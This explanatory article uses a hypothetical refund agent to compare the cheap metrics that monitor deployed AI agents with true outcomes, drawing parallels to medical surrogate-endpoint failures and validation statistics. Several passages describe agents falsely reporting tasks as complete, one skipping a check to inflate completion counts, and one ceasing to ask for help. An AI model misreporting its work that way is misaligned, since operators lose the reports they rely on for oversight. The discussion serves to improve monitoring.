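# Surrogate endpoints and the monitoring of deployed AI agents

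## What do activity and liveness metrics measure, and what is a surrogate endpoint?

A surrogate endpoint is a measure that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about because it is quicker, cheaper or easier to obtain. The term comes from medicine, where a drug trial may track patients' blood pressure instead of waiting to count their strokes. Teams that run AI agents face a similar choice. They can record within seconds whether an agent is running, how much it has done and whether it reports that it has finished, but they may not learn until days later, from another system, whether it did the job.

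An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by calling tools and changing things outside itself, for example by searching a database, sending an email or issuing a payment. A deployed agent does this for real users. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 20 teams that run such agents and a survey of practitioners about 86 systems in production or pilot use. The agents' jobs included preparing requests for insurers to approve medical care and sorting software incidents for engineers. Most of the agents worked under close supervision, and 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened.

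The running example is an invented retailer whose refund agent receives 10,000 valid refund requests a week. For each request, the agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, instructs the payment system to send the refund, writes back to the customer and closes the ticket. The true outcome is the result the agent is meant to bring about, which here is the right amount reaching the right customer. The retailer checks this in the payments ledger after seven days, because a payment can fail or bounce after the agent has closed the ticket.

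### From the heartbeat to the ledger

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources and listed the raw signals that operators can record: infrastructure readings such as delays and errors, logs of an agent's steps and tool calls, the text going into and out of the model, human ratings, business transactions and, where available, the actual outcomes. Teams build measures from these signals, and some measures are closer to the goal than others. From farthest to closest, they are liveness, activity, completion report, model judge's score, user reaction and true outcome.

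A liveness metric indicates whether an agent is running and responding, such as uptime or a regular heartbeat signal. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, has a typical liveness check. Its guide *Configure Liveness, Readiness and Startup Probes* describes checking a program every few seconds by running a small command, requesting a web address or trying to open a network connection. The program counts as healthy if the command exits with code 0, the web request returns a status code from 200 to 399, or the port is open. After repeated failures, Kubernetes kills the program and restarts it. The check is meant to catch frozen software, and restarting is a sensible response to that. But a program can pass without doing any work. The guide's demonstration program only creates an empty file, sleeps for 30 seconds, deletes the file and sleeps again, and it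 passes as long as the file exists.

Computer scientists use "liveness" for a much stronger claim. In the theory of concurrent programs, whose parts run at the same time, a liveness property requires that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) formalizes this by treating a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states. A property P is a liveness property if every finite partial run α has some infinite continuation β such that the whole run αβ satisfies P. In other words, whatever has happened so far, the good thing can still happen. One of the paper's examples is guaranteed service, which means that every request for service is eventually satisfied. For the refund agent, that would mean that every valid request eventually ends in a refund, which is close to the true outcome and much more than a heartbeat can establish. A liveness property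 is also hard to monitor because a finite log can't show that it has been violated. Adding a seven-day deadline fixes that, but in this theory the requirement then becomes a safety property, a claim that some bad thing never happens.

An activity metric counts what the agent does, such as tool calls, tickets closed, and code changes proposed. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends several related figures for production use, including each agent's error rate, the volume of messages between agents, the tokens (units of text that a model reads or writes) used on each type of task, and the share of tasks that needed a human. These figures are good for detecting changes, such as a jump in token use, which often means that an agent is stuck retrying. Judging whether a change is good or bad is harder. The guide lists a rising rate of hand-overs to humans as an early warning of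 declining ability, but a falling rate could come from a better agent or from one that no longer asks for help when it should.

A completion report is the agent's own statement, in words or in a status field, that the task is done. Unlike a heartbeat, it concerns the task, but it comes from the agent being assessed, so its reliability has to be tested experimentally. A run is a false success when the agent reports completion but the state of the system shows that it did not complete the task.

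A model judge is a language model that reads a record of an agent's work and scores it. Of the 31 survey respondents who told Pan and colleagues how they evaluate their agents, 52% used one. The interviewed teams that used judges all paired them with people. Experts reviewed the cases where the judge had low confidence, and at some teams they also reviewed a random sample of the rest. A judge usually reads the same record, so it can miss what happens later. If the bank returns a refund on the third day, the agent's log from the first day won't show it.

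User reactions (ratings, complaints, repeat contacts, continued use) come from people outside the system who have experienced the result, but they are hard to interpret. An agent can pass every benchmark and still lose its intended users. *Adoption Telemetry* (2026) points out that monitoring platforms record this only as falling usage, without showing what kind of failure caused it. Ratings can also be misleadingly high, because a customer who has just read that the money is on its way may leave five stars before knowing whether it arrives.

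The true outcome, checked in the world or in the system of record, is at the near end. Even this does not cover everything an operator should care about, because an agent can reach a correct answer through an unsafe action, as Naveed and colleagues note.

### Why the cheap measures fill the dashboard

Liveness metrics, activity metrics and completion reports are easy to collect because the software that runs the agent produces them immediately for every run. They take much the same form for a refund agent as for a coding agent, so one monitoring product can serve both. To measure true outcomes, someone has to decide what counts as correct for the particular job, find the system that records it, wait for the outcome to be recorded, and match the records to the agent's runs.

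The interviews by Pan and colleagues show that teams are drawn to measures that are easy to count. Teams commonly measured productivity by comparing how long tasks took with and without the agent. Benefits such as lower risk take much longer to confirm, and only 12% of respondents gave risk reduction as a reason for building an agent, while 80% gave productivity. Compilers and test suites can check a coding agent's work quickly, but a team using an AI agent for insurance learned of the agent's mistakes only through delayed consequences, such as financial losses or late approvals for patients.

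Operators look at other things too. In the same survey, 74% relied on people to check the agent's outputs. That figure is also based on 31 answers, and the researchers expect the sample to lean towards their own professional networks. An expert who approves the refund agent's output has checked the instruction to pay, but not the payment itself.

### Surrogate and true endpoints

In medicine, the endpoint of a clinical trial is a precisely defined variable that researchers analyse to answer the trial's question. The true endpoint is the clinical outcome. The *BEST (Biomarkers, EndpointS, and other Tools) Resource* (2016), a glossary from the Biomarker Working Group of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the National Institutes of Health (NIH), defines that outcome by how a person "feels, functions or survives". A surrogate endpoint substitutes for a direct measure of the outcome,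 and researchers expect it to predict the clinical benefit.

Blood pressure is a familiar example of a surrogate endpoint. A trial that counts strokes has to enrol many people and follow them for a long time, because few of them will have a stroke in any one month. Blood pressure can be measured in every patient at each visit, and many trials with a range of drugs have shown that lowering systolic pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) lowers the risk of stroke. A new trial can therefore use blood pressure as its endpoint and finish sooner with fewer patients, as FDA's *Surrogate Endpoint Resources for Drug and Biologic Development* explains. Sometimes a surrogate is also used because waiting for the clinical outcome would be unethical. Surrogates are a normal part of drug regulation, and FDA relied on them for 45% of its new drug approvals between 2010 and 2012.

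Blood pressure is accepted as a surrogate because trial evidence supports it. Regulators grade surrogates by such evidence as "candidate", "reasonably likely" or "validated", and the criteria for "validated" are demanding. The FDA-NIH Biomarker Working Group also defines a weaker measure, the pharmacodynamic biomarker, which indicates that a drug is active in the body but does not necessarily support any conclusion about whether the drug helps. It closely resembles an activity metric. *The use of validated and nonvalidated surrogate endpoints* reproduces a four-level ranking that Fleming and Powers proposed in 2012. A correlate that measures only biological activity is at the lowest level, below two kinds of surrogate and the true measure of efficacy.

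This ranking sorts measures by the evidence supporting them, whereas the order from heartbeat to ledger sorts them by how close they are to the result, so the two can disagree. A blood pressure reading is far removed from a stroke but ranks high because trials support it. In principle, a count of an agent's actions could rank as high if similar evidence supported it. A customer rating is close to the result, but it doesn't rank high until someone has compared ratings with refunds.

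### What NIST found about monitoring in practice

For deployed AI systems, very little of that comparing has happened. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, surveyed the field for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which published the report in March 2026 as NIST AI 800-4. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025: one for 33 federal specialists, one for 26 outside specialists and one with 157 attendees from a wider consortium. (The report gives the total as over 250, more than these figures add up to.) The staff also built up a literature review from 23 papers to 87. Two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme, and the team sorted excerpts from the papers under the same headings. The result was six categories of monitoring, each with a guiding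 question:

- Functionality: does the system continue to work as intended?
- Operational: does it maintain consistent service across its infrastructure?
- Human factors: is it transparent to people, and of high quality?
- Security: is it secure against attacks and misuse?
- Compliance: does it adhere to the relevant regulations and directives?
- Large-scale impacts: does it promote human flourishing?

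For the refund agent, the difference between the operational and functional questions matters most. Uptime and response times address only the operational question. As Naveed and colleagues observe, a machine learning system can stay available and return technically valid responses while the quality or safety of those responses declines.

Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methods and even common terminology for monitoring as "nascent". On functionality, participants seemed more troubled by how to monitor than by what to monitor. They lacked good sets of known correct answers for comparison, and one of the reviewed papers describes such answers in live settings as often delayed, costly or entirely unavailable. Participants also cited the cost of thorough monitoring and the streetlight effect, the habit of searching where data are easy to get. This testimony comes from notes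 of unrecorded meetings and from papers dated no later than June 2025. It shows which difficulties practitioners recognise, but not how often a given metric is misleading.

In a November 2026 review by Naveed and colleagues, 45 of the 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool offered no formal evaluation of it. Another 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated it in live production. These counts probably make the field look somewhat worse than it is, because 39 of the review's 94 sources were websites for tools, where few readers would expect an experiment. Still, nine is a small number, and a live evaluation of a monitoring tool may not test whether its metrics predict real outcomes.

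### Two versions of the refund agent

Suppose the retailer has been running version A of its agent and tries version B, each for a week with 10,000 valid requests.

| Measure | Version A | Version B |
|---|---|---|
| Uptime | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Tickets closed | 9,500 | 9,800 |
| Refunds the agent reports as completed | 9,000 | 9,500 |
| Refunds correct in the ledger after seven days | 8,100 | 7,900 |

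The liveness metric was the same for both versions, since each was down for about ten minutes in its week. The activity metric rose by 300 tickets and completion reports rose by 500, but correct refunds fell by 200, from 81% of requests to 79%. If the two weeks' requests were similar, chance alone would rarely produce a drop this large, because with 10,000 requests per week, two percentage points is about three and a half standard errors.

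Subtracting correct refunds from reported ones also gives the minimum number of false successes. Version A reports 9,000 completed refunds and the ledger shows 8,100 correct ones, so at least 900 of its reports, or one in ten, are wrong. For version B, at least 1,600 are wrong, or about one in six. The retailer can't see these errors until it checks the ledger. When the week ends, it has only uptime, ticket counts and completion reports, each of which either supports switching to version B or is neutral.

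## How did medical surrogates that looked sound mislead doctors?

Version B of the refund agent matched or beat version A on every early figure, yet it paid fewer customers correctly. Medicine has well-documented cases of the same kind. Doctors prescribed treatments that steadied the heartbeat, thickened bone, improved cholesterol or lowered blood sugar, and randomized trials then showed that patients who received them died or broke bones more often. Statisticians call it a surrogate paradox when a change worsens the true outcome even though it improves a surrogate that is positively related to that outcome.

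### How a surrogate and an outcome come apart

A surrogate is most trustworthy when the disease harms the patient only through it and the treatment acts only through it, because whatever the treatment does for the patient then shows up in the surrogate. In a 1996 paper, the biostatisticians Thomas Fleming and David DeMets described how real cases depart from this ideal. Fleming reviewed these departures, with examples, in a talk that appears in the Institute of Medicine's *Perspectives on Biomarker and Surrogate Endpoint Evaluation* (2011).

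Some surrogates are not on the causal path to the outcome. Pregnant women with HIV who have more CD4 cells, a type of immune cell, are less likely to pass the virus to their babies. Interleukin-2 raises the CD4 count, but according to Fleming, giving it late in pregnancy has no effect on transmission, because the count plays no part in how the virus passes from mother to child. Doctors can still use the count to identify women at higher risk. Fleming accepts correlation as enough for diagnosis or prognosis, but it isn't enough for judging a treatment. Tool calls could be a similar marker in an agent's metrics. Runs that end in a correct refund may contain more of them because the agent looked up the order, but a change that merely makes the agent call tools more often won't lead to more correct refunds.

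A disease can also harm patients through several paths while the surrogate covers only one. Doctors who rely on the surrogate will then overrate a treatment that works only on that path and underrate one that works on the others. Fleming's example of an underrated treatment is gamma-interferon for chronic granulomatous disease, an immune disorder that exposes children to serious infections. Researchers had planned to judge the drug by how much it increased the killing of bacteria, partly to spare half the children three placebo injections a week. They worried that this measure might mislead them, so they ran a trial with a clinical endpoint instead. The drug cut the clinical endpoint by 70% but had no measurable effect on bacterial killing, so under the original plan they would have discarded a treatment that worked. Operators can overrate a refund agent that becomes better at sending payments,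 because it will report more completed refunds even if it gets the amount wrong as often as before.

The treatment may also affect the patient in a way unrelated to the disease or the surrogate, which pharmacologists call an off-target effect. Similarly, version B of the refund agent could have produced its extra completion reports by skipping a check on customers' card details, and a count of reports would not show the payments that then bounced.

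### Denser bone that broke more often

Fracture risk rises as people lose bone, so a drug that restores bone ought to lower that risk. In the 1980s sodium fluoride was the only drug known to stimulate new bone. The standard treatments, oestrogen and calcitonin, slowed bone loss but added little bone, as Lindsay (1990) explained in *Fluoride and Bone*, an editorial in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Almost no well-controlled study had counted fractures in women taking fluoride, and in the early 1980s the US National Institutes of Health asked researchers to propose such studies.

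One of the resulting trials enrolled 202 postmenopausal women with osteoporosis and previous vertebral fractures. All took a calcium supplement, and the researchers randomly assigned them to 75 mg of sodium fluoride a day or a placebo for four years. Compared with placebo, fluoride raised median bone density by 35% in the lower spine and 12% in the neck of the thigh bone. The fluoride group had 163 new vertebral fractures and the placebo group had 136, a difference that chance could explain. Outside the spine, there were 72 fractures with fluoride and 24 with placebo, which chance could not easily explain. Most of the limb fractures were incomplete, but Lindsay noted that complete ones were also twice as frequent with fluoride.

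The quality of the new bone explains this result. Fluoride enters the mineral crystals of bone and changes their size and structure, and the bone that forms can be disorganized, more like immature bone than adult bone. And while density rose in the spine, it fell by 4% in the shaft of the radius, a forearm bone made mostly of dense outer bone. A spine scan measures the gain but not the poor structure or the loss elsewhere. Of Fleming and DeMets's mechanisms, this best fits the one in which several paths lead to the outcome, since density is only one of the things that make bone strong. However, fluoride's damage to the crystals is also an effect that the surrogate doesn't measure.

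Lindsay's editorial still recommends measuring bone density to find women at high risk of fracture, but it rejects bone mass gained with fluoride as a stand-in for fewer fractures, whatever the dose or preparation. A later pooled analysis of trials, *Fluoride for the Treatment of Postmenopausal Osteoporotic Fractures* (Haguenauer, Welch and Shea, 2000), supports that judgement. Fluoride increased density in the lower spine without reducing vertebral fractures, and higher doses led to more fractures outside the spine.

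### Fewer irregular beats, more deaths

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. By the 1980s doctors had drugs that suppressed these beats, and the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether suppressing them saved lives. The investigators randomly assigned patients to a drug or placebo only if one of the trial drugs had already suppressed their extra beats, so every participant had met the surrogate endpoint before the comparison began.

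The patients took encainide, flecainide or a matching placebo. After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo, according to NEJM Journal Watch's summary of the final count. Arrhythmia, the disturbed heart rhythm that the drugs were meant to prevent, killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. Accounts of the size of the risk differ somewhat. Fleming spoke of a tripled death rate, and *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, a 2026 review, gives a 2.5-fold increase in all deaths and a 3.6-fold increase in deaths from arrhythmia. The final counts give increases of about 2.4-fold and 2.6-fold. The review's higher figures match an earlier tally in DeMets's lecture slides, *Role and Potential of Surrogate Outcomes*, which report 56 deaths on the drugs, 33 of them sudden, and 22 on placebo, 9 of them sudden.

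Nonfatal dangerous rhythms, fainting, heart failure and repeat heart attacks were no more common with the drugs than with placebo, so a doctor who watched for these as well as for extra beats would have seen nothing wrong. The trial's investigators could not identify the mechanism behind the deaths, but they found that 11 patients on the drugs and 3 on placebo died of shock after a new heart attack. Nonfatal heart attacks were equally common in both groups, so the drugs may have made a new attack harder to survive. Fleming classifies the case as an off-target effect.

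A third drug, moricizine, stayed in the trial after the investigators stopped the other two. In the first two weeks of treatment after a heart attack, 17 of 665 patients taking moricizine died or had a cardiac arrest, compared with 3 of 660 who took a placebo or nothing. Over the longer term, there were 49 deaths or cardiac arrests from arrhythmia with moricizine and 42 with placebo. That difference could easily be due to chance, but there was no sign of a benefit.

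It is less clear how widely the lesson applies. The 2026 review objects that doctors went on to avoid flecainide in many kinds of structural heart disease, although CAST had enrolled only patients who had had a heart attack between six days and two years earlier. A surrogate's failure, like its success, is shown only for the patients and treatments tested.

The heart failure drug milrinone strengthens the heart's contractions, and patients even felt better on it. DeMets's slides list improvements in cardiac output, exercise tolerance and symptoms as the reasons for testing whether it prolonged life. The trial enrolled 1,088 patients with severe heart failure. Fleming names milrinone among the drugs that improved the heart's pumping but increased deaths.

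### Better cholesterol, more deaths

Two kinds of evidence supported torcetrapib, a drug that blocks CETP, a protein that moves cholesterol between particles in the blood. People with more HDL cholesterol, often called good cholesterol, have less coronary heart disease, and people in Japan with an inherited lack of CETP had extremely high HDL. *Illuminating HDL* (Rader, 2007) describes the "great anticipation" that torcetrapib would settle whether raising HDL prevents heart disease.

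The ILLUMINATE trial enrolled 15,067 patients at high cardiovascular risk. All of them took atorvastatin, a statin that lowers harmful LDL cholesterol, and the investigators randomly assigned half of them to take torcetrapib as well. After a year, HDL had risen by 72% in the torcetrapib group and LDL had fallen by 25%. Both changes suggested fewer heart attacks, but the rate of major cardiovascular events was 25% higher than with atorvastatin alone, and the rate of death from any cause was 58% higher (95% confidence interval 14% to 119%). The company announced in December 2006 that the trial had ended early.

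Much of the later discussion concerned blood pressure. Torcetrapib raised systolic pressure by 5.4 mm Hg and increased aldosterone, a hormone that regulates salt and can damage blood vessels. Rader points out that other CETP blockers do not raise blood pressure, and thinks these off-target effects probably contributed to the cardiovascular deaths. But the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose systolic pressure rose more had a lower death rate than those whose pressure rose less, which fits badly with that explanation. Cancer killed 24 patients on torcetrapib and 14 in the comparison group, while infections killed 9 on torcetrapib and none in the comparison group. Rader found these deaths much harder to explain by either route.

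The surrogate itself may also have been at fault. HDL particles help carry cholesterol back to the liver for disposal, and in humans CETP probably helps much of that cholesterol through the last part of the route. Blocking CETP could therefore raise the amount of HDL in the blood by slowing the removal of cholesterol, in which case a higher HDL level would reflect cholesterol still waiting to be cleared. Rader left both explanations open, and the College's summary describes the conclusive cause as unknown.

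### Lower blood sugar, more deaths

Doctors track diabetes with glycated haemoglobin (HbA1c), which reflects average blood sugar over the previous two to three months. In observational studies, each additional percentage point of HbA1c was associated with 18% more cardiovascular events and 12 to 14% more deaths. Guidelines began to recommend near-normal levels for some patients before any sufficiently large trial had tested how lowering HbA1c that far affected heart disease. *Effects of Intensive Glucose Lowering in Type 2 Diabetes* (Gerstein, Miller and colleagues, 2008) reported the result of the Action to Control Cardiovascular Risk in Diabetes (ACCORD) trial, which was designed to test this.

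Researchers randomly assigned 10,251 people with type 2 diabetes and high cardiovascular risk to an HbA1c target of below 6.0% (intensive treatment) or 7.0 to 7.9% (standard treatment). Doctors could use any combination of drugs to reach the target. Within a year, median HbA1c had fallen from 8.1% to 6.4% in the intensive group and 7.5% in the standard group. After an average of 3.5 years, 257 patients in the intensive group had died, compared with 203 in the standard group, or roughly one extra death for every 95 patients treated intensively. The safety committee recommended ending the intensive treatment 17 months early.

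The trial's main outcome would not have revealed this. It combined nonfatal heart attacks, nonfatal strokes and cardiovascular deaths, and it occurred in 352 intensively treated patients and 371 others, a small difference in favour of intensive treatment. Under intensive treatment, nonfatal heart attacks fell from 4.6% to 3.6% of patients while cardiovascular deaths rose from 1.8% to 2.6%, but the combined total hid the rise in deaths. An outcome measured directly in patients can therefore also mislead if it combines events of very different importance.

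Low blood sugar was the most obvious possible cause of the extra deaths. Episodes requiring medical assistance occurred at a rate of 3.1% a year in the intensive group and 1.0% in the standard group. But the committee that reviewed causes of death judged only one death in each group to be probably related to low blood sugar. *Severe hypoglycaemia and absolute risk of cause-specific mortality in individuals with type 2 diabetes* notes that patients who had such episodes died more often in both arms of the trial, and that some later studies support the explanation while others contradict it. Other possible causes include the speed of the reduction, drug interactions and the level reached. Gerstein and colleagues could not separate them, because doctors adjusted each patient's treatment during the trial.

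The harm also looks smaller over a longer period. *Nine-Year Effects of 3.7 Years of Intensive Glycemic Control on Cardiovascular Outcomes* covers 8,601 participants and reports a neutral effect on death from any cause. The excess risk of cardiovascular death was 49% during intensive treatment and still 20% over the whole period. ACCORD is thus the hardest of the four trials to assign to a mechanism. The treatment most likely had an effect that HbA1c does not measure, but nobody has identified it.

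### Sound for one treatment, unsound for another

Whether lowering LDL cholesterol helps patients live longer has depended on the treatment used. Fleming cites a pooled analysis of 50 trials of early cholesterol treatments, including diets, fibrates and hormones. The treatments lowered LDL by about 10% but had no overall effect on survival, because deaths from other causes rose as coronary deaths fell. More potent statins lowered LDL by about 30%, and reductions of that size began to predict longer survival. Then torcetrapib lowered LDL by a quarter, but more patients died. Because treatments that lower LDL can differ in their other effects, Fleming wants to validate each surrogate separately for each class of treatment.

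Fleming also described a trial in patients with end-stage kidney disease, who often have too few red blood cells. A standard dose of the drug Epogen partly corrected this, and researchers tested whether a higher dose that restored a normal level would prevent deaths and heart attacks. Within both dose groups, patients whose haematocrit (the share of blood volume made up of red cells) was ten points higher had a 30% lower risk of death. The higher dose raised haematocrit by nearly ten points, so one would have expected deaths to fall by about a quarter, but they rose by 30%. He attributes the increase to off-target effects, probably including blood clots.

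In both groups of this trial, haematocrit predicted the true outcome from one patient to the next, which is called individual-level surrogacy. This is easy to confuse with trial-level surrogacy, which means that a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the true outcome. Haematocrit failed badly as a trial-level surrogate. Torcetrapib produced a similar pattern. Among the patients who took it, those whose HDL rose most had fewer cardiovascular events, although the group as a whole had more than the control group.

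A surrogate can also be sound for one outcome but not for another. DeMets's slides describe a trial of tight blood sugar control that followed 1,441 people with diabetes for an average of six years. Tight control reduced visual impairment and the need for laser surgery, even though small defects in the blood vessels of the retina, an early surrogate for blindness, had at first worsened. Blood sugar has been a much less reliable surrogate for heart disease. *Surrogate endpoints in trials* (Ciani, Manyara and colleagues, 2022) describes the case of rosiglitazone, which US and European regulators approved in 1999 and 2000 because it lowered blood sugar and HbA1c. Later trials found no cardiovascular benefit and more hospital admissions for heart failure.

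The same problem can arise when a team changes an agent. The agent's completion reports might track correct refunds well while the team improves how it looks up orders, but stop tracking them once the team rewrites the instruction about when to report completion.

### Surrogates that have served well

Blood pressure has the supporting evidence that HDL lacked. In the trials of blood pressure drugs, the size of a drug's effect on pressure accurately predicted the size of its effect on the clinical outcome. Fleming accepts blood pressure as a validated surrogate, but only for the types of drug and the outcomes in those trials. He also cites very large reductions in blood pressure as an example of where more isn't always better. *Why clinical trial outcomes fail to translate into benefits for patients* adds pressure inside the eye, for glaucoma, as another well-established surrogate.

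HIV viral load, the amount of virus in the blood, directly measures the cause of the disease, and regulators have licensed HIV drugs based on it. In 2011, Fleming thought viral load was probably a fairly reliable guide to whether a treatment prevents AIDS-related illness and death if the treatment keeps the virus undetectable for a year in patients with CD4 counts below 150. He thought it was much more complicated to predict the long-term prospects of newly infected people from viral load, though a quick answer would be most useful for them.

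The CD4 count has worked less well as a surrogate for the effects of HIV drugs. In a trial of 467 patients that DeMets describes, two drugs' effects on the count differed by 20 cells after two months, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Yet 157 patients on one drug and 152 on the other developed AIDS or died.

Colon cancer is perhaps the clearest example of evidence at the right level. An analysis of 18 randomized trials of chemotherapy, given after surgery to kill any remaining cancer, compared each treatment's effect on recurrence with its effect on survival, and the two were proportional. However, Fleming remarked that surrogates tend to work best where they are needed least. In colon cancer, recurrence comes so soon before death that measuring it instead of survival saves relatively little time.

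### How much larger the effects look

Outright reversals like CAST are probably uncommon. Ciani, Buyse and colleagues (2013) describe complete failures of surrogates as relatively rare. Their *Comparison of treatment effect sizes associated with surrogate and final patient relevant outcomes* measures a milder and more widespread problem. They took randomized trials from six leading medical journals in 2005 and 2006 and matched 84 whose main outcome was a surrogate with 101 that measured how patients felt, functioned or survived.

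The main analysis covered the 134 trials with yes-or-no outcomes and compared their odds ratios. A trial's odds ratio is the odds of a bad result with treatment divided by the odds without it, so a lower number means a larger benefit. The average was 0.51 for surrogate outcomes and 0.76 for patient outcomes. In the statistical model, effects were 47% larger in surrogate trials (95% confidence interval 7% to 101%). Surrogate trials were also more likely to report a positive result (62% against 37%).

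That average is uncertain. Adjusting for whether a trial took place at a single hospital reduced the difference to 28%, with a confidence interval that included zero. Adding trials with continuous outcomes, such as weight, left the estimate at 44% but made it too imprecise to rule out no difference. The comparison is also between different treatments, so it can't show how far any one surrogate exaggerated the benefit of the drug that moved it. A larger effect on a surrogate need not be an error, since a drug may well change blood pressure more than it changes the risk of stroke. The error is to treat the effect on blood pressure as the effect on stroke risk. The study also excluded trials that ended early, which would have ruled out CAST, ILLUMINATE and ACCORD.

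A later study, *Comparison of treatment effect sizes from pivotal and postapproval trials of novel therapeutics approved by the FDA based on surrogate markers of disease*, attempted a more direct comparison by following the same approved drugs over time. Like the 2013 study, it found larger effects in the original surrogate-based trials than in later trials that measured patient outcomes. But it had only three such later trials to compare, and their treatments and comparison groups rarely matched the originals exactly, so the size of the difference remains uncertain.

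Surrogate trials also tend to be too small and too short to detect harm reliably. In the 2013 sample, they had a median of 371 patients, about half as many as the other trials, and their median follow-up for chronic diseases was 255 days, compared with 730 for the others. About 185 patients in a trial of 371 would receive the treatment. ACCORD's increase in deaths, one percentage point over 3.5 years, would mean about two extra deaths among them. The death rates in ACCORD also did not begin to diverge until after the first year.

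The rarity of known failures is only partly reassuring, because researchers have never checked whether many surrogates reliably show how treatments affect patients. *Associations between surrogate markers and clinical outcomes for non-oncologic chronic disease treatments* (2024) looked for pooled trial evidence on 37 surrogates that FDA has accepted for chronic diseases other than cancer. It found no analysis of whether treatment effects on the surrogate match effects on patients for 22 of them, and few of the analyses for the other 15 reported strong evidence of a match.

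## What must be shown before a surrogate can stand in for the outcome?

Between 17% and 78% of clinical trials use a surrogate as their main outcome, depending on the disease and on how broadly one defines a surrogate (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)*, 2024). In 1989 the biostatistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of whether a surrogate can stand in for the true outcome, and most later methods either correct problems with his test or offer an alternative to it. Three symbols are enough to describe these methods. Z is the treatment (1 for patients who receive it and 0 for those who don't), S is the surrogate, and T is the true outcome. For the refund agent, Z would be the version in use, S its completion report, and T a correct refund in the ledger.

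### Prentice's definition and criteria

Prentice defined a surrogate by what researchers can conclude from testing it. If S is a surrogate for T, a test of whether the treatment affects S is also a valid test of whether it affects T. Buyse and Molenberghs (1998), in *Criteria for the Validation of Surrogate Endpoints in Randomized Experiments*, write the definition as

f(S | Z) = f(S) ⇔ f(T | Z) = f(T)

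Here f(S) is the distribution of S among all patients and f(S | Z) is its distribution among patients who received a given treatment. In words, the treatment affects the surrogate if and only if it affects the true outcome.

Checking this directly would take a large number of separate experiments. Researchers therefore use four criteria that they can examine in a single trial:

- f(S | Z) ≠ f(S): the treatment affects the surrogate.
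- f(T | Z) ≠ f(T): the treatment affects the true outcome.
- f(T | S) ≠ f(T): the surrogate predicts the true outcome.
- f(T | S, Z) = f(T | S): among patients with the same surrogate value, the treatment makes no further difference to the true outcome.

The last of these, the independence criterion, does most of the work. In each arm of a trial, the distribution of the outcome is an average over the possible surrogate values:

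f(T | Z) = ∫ f(T | S, Z) f(S | Z) dS

If the independence criterion holds, f(T | S, Z) becomes f(T | S), and Z remains only in f(S | Z). The treatment can then change the outcome only by changing how many patients have each surrogate value, so a treatment that leaves those numbers unchanged has no effect on the outcome.

The reverse inference, from a changed surrogate to a changed outcome, is safe only when S has two possible values. Buyse and Molenberghs constructed an example with three values and 500 patients in each arm. The outcome occurs in 20% of patients with a low S, 50% of those with a middle S and 80% of those with a high S, whichever treatment they had. Compared with the control arm, the treated arm has 200 fewer patients with a middle S, 100 more with a low S and 100 more with a high S. The treatment changes S, and S predicts the outcome, but the outcome occurs in 280 patients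 in each arm.

### Why a missing effect proves little

The independence criterion is very demanding because it allows no effect outside the surrogate, like the one the antiarrhythmic drugs probably had. An ordinary significance test also can't confirm that the criterion is met, since it can reject the hypothesis that no effect remains but can't prove it. If the test finds nothing, there may be no remaining effect, or the trial may have had too few patients to detect one.

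Buyse and Molenberghs give the example of a trial of interferon-alpha in 190 patients with age-related macular degeneration, a disease that gradually destroys sight. The surrogate was losing at least two lines on a reading chart after six months, and the true outcome was losing at least three lines after a year. The drug did harm, with 54% of patients taking it losing at least three lines, compared with 38% on placebo. Early loss strongly predicted later loss. Of the patients who had lost at least two lines at six months, 80% had lost at least three at a year, compared with 17% of the others.

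The test for independence compares the two arms among patients with the same surrogate value. Among patients without early loss, 9 of 40 on interferon and 9 of 65 on placebo went on to lose three lines. Among those with early loss, 38 of 47 on interferon and 30 of 38 on placebo did. Adjusting for early loss reduced the odds ratio for the drug's effect from 1.93 to 1.44. The ratio was no longer significantly different from 1 (P = 0.34), so anyone who applied the criteria mechanically would have accepted the surrogate.

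If the trial had included 1,900 patients with the same proportions, the surrogate would have failed. Buyse and Molenberghs calculate that it would have accounted for between 22% and 75% of the drug's effect, so part of the effect would clearly have occurred by another route. A surrogate can therefore pass in a small trial but fail in a larger one. In *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*, MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015) conclude that the criteria can rule out a poor surrogate, given enough patients, but can never validate a good one.

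Even in a larger trial, adjusting for S in the analysis differs from holding S fixed in an experiment. *Bayesian meta‐analytical methods to incorporate multiple surrogate endpoints in drug development process* points out that Prentice's model ignores common causes of the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure and frail patients tend to have higher pressure. A treated patient with a reading of 140 may be frailer than an untreated patient with the same reading, because the drug lowered the first patient's pressure. Comparing the two mixes the drug's effect with the effect of frailty, which can hide a direct effect of the drug or create the appearance of one.

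### The proportion of the effect explained

In 1992 Freedman, Graubard and Schatzkin suggested measuring how much of the treatment's effect the surrogate captures instead of testing whether it captures everything. Let β be the effect of Z on T, and β_S the effect that remains after adjusting for S. The proportion explained is

PE = (β − β_S) / β

The proportion explained (PE) equals 1 if no treatment effect remains after adjusting for the surrogate, and 0 if adjusting makes no difference. Freedman and his co-authors would accept a surrogate if the lower confidence limit of PE exceeded a chosen value such as 0.5 or 0.75.

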